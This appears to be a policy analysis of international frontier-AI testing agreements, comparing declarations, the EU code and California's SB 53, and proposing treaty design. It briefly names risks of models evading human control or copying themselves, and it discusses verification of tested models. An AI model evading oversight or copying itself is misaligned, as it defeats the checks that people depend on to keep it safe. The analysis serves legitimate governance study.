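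Proposals for a stronger institution mostly follow one of two models. The first is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets standards and inspects nuclear facilities. The institution proposed in the Call for Control is closest to this model, because it would set standards and enable verification. The second is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where countries do research together. *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance*, by Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues (2024), includes an essay on what a "CERN for AI" might do. Such a laboratory could develop better tests, but companies would not have to use them unless governments required it.

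### Where the main players stand

The United States has the most leading developers and the clearest objection to a new institution. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that Washington would press G20 members not to create AI oversight bodies. By 3 September, G20 countries had agreed on principles for emerging technologies that aim to speed up innovation, investment and growth (IANS, 2026, *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles*). Trump also rejected the global rules that Burnham proposed at the UN (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*).

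The American government does sign international AI texts that suit its priorities. In November it and nine other countries, including Britain, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs (2026), *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). That aim could conflict with a testing treaty, because foreign evaluators would need access to some of the most sensitive AI technology.

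China generally prefers the UN to smaller Western-led groups, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Since 2023 it has required security assessments for many public generative AI services, so it does not object to compulsory checks in general. But those checks focus on content the government considers harmful or illegal, and the government has not offered to let foreign evaluators examine Chinese models before release.

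Observers disagree about whether the United States and China are getting closer to an agreement. President Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that the meeting gave the two countries' discussions of AI a more pragmatic frame. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that they are moving further apart. The meeting may have improved relations without making either government more willing to let the other inspect its developers.

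Most countries that signed the Call or the Paris Declaration host no developer at the very front of the field. They would gain information and influence from a testing treaty and give up fairly little, so their support is weaker evidence that states are moving towards a treaty than American or Chinese support would be. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) accepts that Britain can lead on global guardrails but argues that it needs both the United States and China. Burnham has also described a "coalition of the willing" among richer countries. Such a coalition could act without the United States or China, whereas the G20 includes both and works by consensus.

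Leading companies have an unusual reason to want a treaty, since the pause that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed depends on competitors in other countries verifiably stopping too. No company or government can arrange that alone, as national laws stop at the border. Burnham told the committee that people in the labs had said intervention was needed. But the companies that signed in Paris accepted outside evaluation only within their existing arrangements.

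### What a testing treaty would have to settle

Negotiators would have to answer at least five questions. The table sets out how far the main texts have got.

| Question | Council of Europe convention | Call for Control | Paris Declaration | Britain's guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | AI systems in general | Frontier models, undefined | Frontier models, undefined | Not specified |
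| What test? | Left to each country | Common standards, still to come | Common framework, still to come | Draft standards due before the Miami summit |
| Who gets access? | Left to each country | Qualified evaluators, with "sufficient" access | Independent evaluators, within existing arrangements | Independent experts, perhaps inside the labs |
| How do others verify it? | Countries report to one another | Possibly through a new institution | Named as urgent, with no method | Experts check developers |
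| What follows a bad result? | Left to each country | States may meet | Developers must be able to shut models down, but no result triggers it | People can "step in" |

#### Covered models

A computing threshold is easy to write into a treaty, and the EU, California and South Korea all use one. But a fixed number goes out of date as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Suppose each year they need only a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same ability. After three years, a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations would need about 4 percent of that amount, and a treaty with a threshold of 10^26 would not cover it.

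A threshold based on capability would not have this problem, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the treaty covered it. Negotiators could combine the two by requiring a quick first test for models above a low computing threshold and a full evaluation for those that do well on it. They would also need a way to update the numbers without ratifying a new treaty each time.

#### A common test

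National institutes have made the most progress here, through their joint exercises, but a treaty would also have to specify details such as the number of attempts. Claude Mythos Preview completed the British network attack in 30 percent of attempts. If that is a model's true success rate and attempts are independent, a tester who tries once has a 70 percent chance of seeing no success. The chance falls to 34 percent with three attempts and to about 3 percent with ten.

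A public repository like the one promised in Paris lets outsiders check how evaluators reached their results, but a developer could train a model on the published tasks and make its score meaningless. A secret test avoids this, but other countries then have to trust whoever runs it. One compromise would be to publish the method and keep the tasks secret.

#### Access and secrecy

The least intrusive option is for each government to test its own developers' models and share the results. This is close to what governments discussed at Bletchley, but each would have to trust foreign testers to be competent and honest. Joint teams would give other governments more confidence. They could work on the developer's own computers so the model's weights would stay on site, although the developer would have to trust the inspectors not to steal its methods.

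Even close allies have found this difficult. In September, the White House asked for models to be withheld from British testers. Test results can be sensitive too, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone make it. But companies can also use secrecy to hide weaknesses. The Labour MP Liam Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

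#### Verification

Inspectors would need to confirm that the model a company releases is the one that evaluators tested. They could do this by comparing hashes, which are short digital fingerprints calculated from the files of weights. If the hashes match, the files are almost certainly the same. But even a tiny update changes the hash, and developers update models often. The treaty would have to define how large a change requires a new test. It would also have to cover the tools around the model, which can make the same weights far more capable.

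Undeclared models would be harder to find. Inspectors might look for large data centres and unusual power use, or track shipments of advanced chips. These signs would help them decide where to ask questions but would not prove that anyone had broken the treaty, because a data centre can serve ordinary customers as well as train a new model.

#### Consequences

A failed test could lead to extra safeguards, a delayed release or a ban on sales. Each government might decide this for its own developers, or an international body might decide it for everyone. The Call for Control proposes only that states meet once a model crosses a threshold. As Stanciuc pointed out, the Paris Declaration has no shared risk limits. A country might carry out its tests faithfully under such an agreement, find that a model was dangerous and still let the developer release it.

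Countries would also have to decide how to treat models from outside the treaty. Members could ban sales of untested models, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it. If enough large markets joined, the ban would give foreign developers a commercial reason to cooperate, but it would do little about models whose weights anyone can download.

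## Does deliberate ambiguity help or block binding testing rules?

Vague wording has made it easier for governments and companies to sign texts about testing, but there is little evidence that it has made binding rules more likely. Its effect depends heavily on who decides what terms like "appropriate" testing mean. A loose clause may still require something if a regulator decides, but it may require nothing new if the developer does.

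Ambiguity is deliberate when drafters leave wording open so that parties who disagree can sign the same text. Intent is hard to prove because drafters also write loosely when they are short of time or have not noticed a problem. Governments have published few drafts of the summit texts. The EU's code of practice is easier to study because its drafts are public.

### Arguments for leaving the wording open

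Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal set out the best-known argument for soft law in 2000. A precise, binding rule with an outside judge takes some decisions away from a government, and Abbott and Snidal call this loss a sovereignty cost. Erdélyi and Goldsmith explain that soft law lowers that cost. Negotiators can finish sooner because each word matters less and no parliament has to ratify the result. Governments also gain time to learn about a problem and try solutions before committing themselves.

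Those were good reasons for caution in 2023, when hardly any government had tested a frontier model. A treaty written that year could easily have prescribed tests that were useless for later models.

The same theory also offers a reason to make testing rules binding. Erdélyi and Goldsmith note that governments tend to choose hard law when violations are difficult to detect, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer skipped a test or ran it badly. In 2020 they nevertheless recommended starting international AI governance with soft law, because AI was so new, and making it more formal once governments knew more.

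Drafters of binding law also leave gaps on purpose when they cannot foresee every situation, but they can rely on a court or agency to fill them. The AI declarations have no court or agency to do this.

In the 1990s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the different argument that people can often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. One government may want to test models because it fears terrorists with pathogens, another because it fears losing control of AI, and a company because its customers ask for it. All three could accept a rule that every new model must be tested for biological weapons risks before release.

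Sunstein's argument supports the AI declarations less than it first appears to, because it justifies leaving out the reasons for a test, and the declarations mostly leave out the test itself. He also described people who accept a general principle but disagree about particular cases, which is closer to what happens when 90 countries endorse "trusted" AI.

Supporters can also defend a vague text as a first step, arguing that the wording matters less than getting the main companies to accept the principle. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Yoshua Bengio expected the companies' 2024 commitments to need regulation alongside them.

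### Arguments against it

Vague wording lets each party interpret a text in its own way. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* openly allows this: "Different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions". In the text from Bletchley, governments "recognise their increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations take place, while the UK government's press release said leaders had "agreed" that governments have such a role. The difference is small, but a government that had only recognised a trend could later deny having accepted a duty.

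Soft law can also get in the way of hard law. In 2010 the legal scholar Gregory Shaffer and the political scientist Mark Pollack argued that powerful states with conflicting interests use one to weaken the other. Their main example was genetically modified food, where the United States relied on binding trade rules and the European Union preferred an environmental treaty that gave more weight to precaution. The conflict spread to the Codex Alimentarius, a body that writes voluntary food standards, because trade law had given those standards legal weight. Negotiators then fought much harder over the standards.

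Something similar could happen with AI, because the EU's AI Act tells the drafters of its code to take international approaches into account. Samwald and colleagues cite that instruction as a basis for the code's list of four compulsory risks. Anyone who wants a weaker code therefore has a reason to keep the next declaration weak, though there is no public evidence that anyone has tried. In the clearest conflict so far, Meta instead used the binding Act against the voluntary code. It refused to sign the code, arguing that it went further than the law.

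Companies also tend to be the first to fill the gaps that ambiguity leaves. In August 2024 METR found that three company frameworks, all predating the Seoul summit, expanded on the "high-level objectives" of the Seoul commitments. The frameworks covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or automate AI research. *California SB 53* (2025) later built on such frameworks and required companies to describe how they use "industry-consensus best practices". This helped legislators, who could point to something companies already did, but it also meant that companies had largely written the starting point for their own regulation.

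Floridi raises the last objection, that declarations make people feel protected and so reduce the pressure for a law. He compares declarations to used cars in a market where buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones and so offer less for all of them. Serious promises likewise lose credibility if the public cannot tell them from empty ones.

### Scoring seven testing clauses

A complete clause on testing specifies who must test, for which dangers and when, who outside the company gets access to the model, and what happens if the model fails.

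In the table, a score of 0 means the text is silent or leaves the answer entirely to the developer. A score of 1 means the text gives a partial answer, and a score of 2 means the answer is definite enough that an outsider who knew the facts could usually tell whether a developer had complied. The scores measure precision, not whether the text is binding.

| Text | Who | Dangers | When | Access | Failure | Total |
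|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

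The documents differ in how clearly they define whom they cover. The Seoul text names its companies and defines frontier AI. The EU code applies to signatories whose models pose systemic risk under the AI Act, and SB 53 applies to developers above set thresholds for computing power and revenue. The G7 addresses whoever develops "the most advanced AI systems", and the Call addresses "companies". At Bletchley, developers and governments shared responsibility but did not settle who would run a given test. Nine named companies signed in Paris, but the promises apply to "developers of frontier models", which the text does not define, so Synthesia, which makes AI video tools, might not consider itself one.

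The texts differ in how precisely they define the dangers. The EU code lists four compulsory risks. California defines catastrophic risk by the number of casualties or the amount of damage, and by three kinds of event: expert-level help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading control. Among the purely voluntary texts, the Hiroshima code has the longest list of risks, but testers need only consider it "as appropriate". The Bletchley statement names broad areas such as national security. The Paris signatories name cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control as priorities for a common framework they have yet to write. In Seoul, each company could decide which risks were severe. The Call refers only to "risks".

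Under the EU code, a company must finish a full assessment before it places a model on the market, a term the AI Act defines. California requires a summary of the results by the time of deployment and defines "deploy". The Hiroshima, Bletchley, Seoul and Call texts all mention testing before deployment but don't define the word, which allowed the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Paris text doesn't require testing at any particular stage. Its phrase "across the model lifecycle" covers every stage, so a developer can always say that the test will come later.

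All seven texts mention some form of outside evaluation, but only two address what the evaluator may see. The EU code lists a model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, to be provided as appropriate, along with an adequate computing budget. The Call includes a request for "sufficient access to assess risks". Under SB 53, a large developer must disclose how far outsiders took part in its assessments, and could truthfully report that none did.

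The **Failure** column covers models that do badly on a test; developers that skip the test are a separate problem. No text scores 2. In Seoul and in the EU code, companies promised to hold back a model whose risks are too high, but they set the limit themselves. The G7 asks for "appropriate mitigation" and adds that developers should not deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks. California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but the framework need not include a promise to stop. The Bletchley statement makes developers responsible for reducing risks but doesn't link this to test results. The Call suggests that states might meet after a model crosses a threshold. The Paris developers promise a way to shut models down but don't name a test result that would make them use it.

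Another reader might change several scores by a point. For example, the EU code's score of 2 for access doesn't account for the code's exemptions. The totals give all five questions equal weight, so they may greatly overstate the value of a clause with no consequences.

The five texts without a law behind them score between 2 and 4, and the newest score no higher than the oldest. The EU code and SB 53 score much higher. Precise wording may be a result of the decision to make law rather than its cause, since a legislature that wants to fine companies has to tell them what they must do.

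### "Mandatory" testing in September, "where appropriate" in November

The Call for Control contains the strongest phrase about testing in any of the international texts, "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". However, the signatories address this request to companies, which would put the mandatory testing into their own protocols. In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the separate request to governments covers common standards and incident reporting but not a law on testing. The leaders may have meant a legal duty, but a company could satisfy the literal wording by making testing compulsory for its own staff.

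None of the signatories had to test anything, either. They were governments asking companies to do so, and no company signed.

Seven weeks later in Paris, companies made their own promises in weaker language. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", within their existing practices. The terms "mandatory", "pre-deployment" and "sufficient access" no longer appeared. Five of the governments on the Call's launch list also signed in Paris, so they evidently did not see the two texts as incompatible.

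The companies' presence probably affected the wording, but it may not be the only cause. There is no public drafting record, and Britain, France and Japan, which were also new to the text, may have wanted softer language themselves. People also tend to be bolder when they ask others to act than when they make a promise.

In return, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft put their names to the Paris text. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also agreed that internal governance "must mandate" rigorous red-teaming by their own staff, so the text kept the idea of compulsory testing, but only within companies, where nobody else can check it.

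The most important gain is the promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised. In the version published by the Dutch government, the same sentence adds "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", without the qualifier "where appropriate". The declaration therefore contains two promises about outside evaluation: a nearly unconditional one that a government could rely on, and one with many conditions that a company could rely on. The second is more specific to developers, which would usually favour the company's reading, but nobody has the power to decide which reading is correct.

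How much the compliance promise adds depends on the country:

- In the EU, developers already have to obey the AI Act, so it adds little. The AI Office is not a "national" authority, but that hardly matters because the Act applies anyway.
- The United States has no binding federal standard for frontier testing, and California is not a national authority. For now, American developers have promised to comply with very little there.
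- Britain could formally recognise the testing standards that its AI Security Institute is preparing. The companies that signed would then have promised in advance to follow them, even if Parliament never passed a law.

The word "recognised" also has a weakness, because a government can recognise a standard that somebody else wrote, including a feeble one from an industry group. But the authorities would still make that choice, whereas the "where appropriate" clause leaves the choice to the developer.

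California uses a similar technique for incident reports only, but unlike the Paris promise, it is backed by law. The state may designate a federal guidance document whose reporting rules are equivalent to or stricter than its own. If a developer chooses to follow that document and fails to comply, it breaks California law, even though the guidance itself may not be binding.

### Does agreement require vague wording?

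The EU code scored as the least vague of the seven texts, yet 21 companies signed all of it, compared with 16 at the launch in Seoul and nine in Paris. The comparison is imperfect, because many of the 21 have no model with systemic risk and so give up little by accepting the safety chapter. Signing the code also brings legal advantages that a declaration cannot offer. Still, the code shows that leading developers will sign a detailed text if a law backs it.

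For governments, the argument that vague wording increases participation is stronger. The United States and China have both signed AI declarations, but none of those declarations defined a test.

Negotiators can also compromise by weakening a rule while keeping it precise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before its passage, lists changes that answered opponents' concerns. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and took risk assessments for internal use out of public view. Each change weakened the bill, but the lower maximum penalty is as precise as the original.

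The bill stayed vague about methods. According to the committee, it "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic supported it, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it despite the concessions and the open wording.

The first draft of the EU code called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final text replaces the vague word "sufficient" with detailed rules on evaluators, but it also exempts a model that is about as safe as a reference model. The reference model can be one that went on sale before the code appeared and never went through the code's procedure, provided the company knows it well and has no reasonable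 grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The AI Office might have read "sufficient" as requiring more than the final rules do, or a company might have read it as requiring less. The exact text removed both possibilities and gave outsiders a standard to measure companies against. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the code's requirements with the practice of eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed the code.

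#### Room to learn

Governments have learned a lot about testing since 2023 by building institutes and running tests, not because the wording was vague. The G7 described its code as a "living document", yet its position on testing barely changed in three years. California wrote exact definitions and told its Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027. An exact rule with a regular review can therefore also leave room to learn, although the legislature can ignore the recommendations.

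The EU code lets companies choose their testing methods but requires them to explain those methods. It lists question sets, red-teaming, simulations and studies with people as examples. If a company can show that a cheaper method gives equal or better safety, the code says that others should consider adopting it. The regulator, the AI Office, sees the results and can learn from the company's experiments.

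#### Sovereignty costs and political pressure

Britain's experience shows that a non-binding text may only postpone the difficulties of a binding one. In the *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, UK ministers wrote that their planned frontier AI law would "build on the voluntary commitments" from Bletchley and Seoul. Signing those texts had barely limited Britain's freedom of action, but it did not stop ministers from later worrying about losing access to American models.

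British officials cited the voluntary commitments as a foundation for their planned law, as California's legislators did with company frameworks. This also counts against the idea that declarations simply make a law seem unnecessary. Floridi could reply that the voluntary arrangements made it easier to delay legislation, which is plausible but unproven.

### Did the exact parts travel further?

Comparing clauses within the same text avoids some problems of comparing different summits, because the same parties signed every clause on the same day. In three cases, the more exact part had more influence. The OECD's definition of AI entered several laws, while its safety principle did not create a testing duty. The Hiroshima list of dangers reached the preamble of the EU AI Act, but the G7's call for "appropriate measures" had no comparable influence. In Seoul, the promise with a deadline led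 to a burst of new safety frameworks, while companies and their critics still disagree about what the undated promises require.

The Seoul promise to stop is an important exception. It was one of the firmest clauses in the text, yet several companies later weakened their own versions, and neither California nor New York made it compulsory. It would have been the most expensive promise to keep, so cost may explain the pattern just as well as precision does.

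### Which gaps do the most harm?

There is a good case for leaving test methods open while fixing who must test and what happens afterwards. Methods go out of date quickly, but a legislature can name the responsible company and set the regulator's powers without knowing which test will be best in two years. The EU AI Act largely takes this approach. A detailed description of a biology test would have been of little use in a non-binding declaration.

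Four cases make this rule less tidy.

In California, vague rules on testing methods can keep clearly defined safeguards from applying. Suppose one developer gives its model a multiple-choice quiz on virology, and another runs a laboratory trial with volunteers. Both publish a summary and comply with the law, if their frameworks allow those tests. But if the quiz misses a dangerous ability, the model won't register as reaching the developer's threshold, and the promised safeguards won't apply.

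South Korea's law precisely defines the models its safety duties cover, but when it took effect, the ministry knew of no model that met the definition. A vaguer definition might have given the ministry more room to act.

The Gemini dispute was mainly about when Google had to report, which the Seoul text did not specify. Nobody disputed that Google was responsible for the model.

The proposed release bans in California and New York suggest that clear consequences can stop a bill from becoming law. Leaving out the bans probably helped both states pass a law, though a weaker one. Whether a gap does harm therefore depends on whether one compares the result with a stronger law or with no law.

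Seven texts cannot settle these questions, and these seven are not independent. The Paris signatories cite three of the other six, and many of the same companies and officials were involved in several of them. All seven mention testing, so the comparison leaves out declarations too vague to mention it. The two newest are only weeks old. Governments may also write precisely when they already agree, in which case precise wording is a sign that a binding rule was coming anyway.

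An invented clause shows how much could stay open without leaving the decision to the developer:

> Before anyone outside the company can use a new frontier model, the developer will give it, without safeguards, to an evaluator the government has chosen. The evaluator will decide which tests to run. If it finds a serious danger, the developer will not release the model until the evaluator is satisfied that the danger has gone.

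This clause leaves the methods entirely open, and even "serious danger" is vague, but it specifies who decides. Governments and companies already work together on test methods, but they have never signed an international text that lets an outsider stop a release. That suggests the vague wording mostly hides a disagreement about who decides, and better tests alone will not resolve it.
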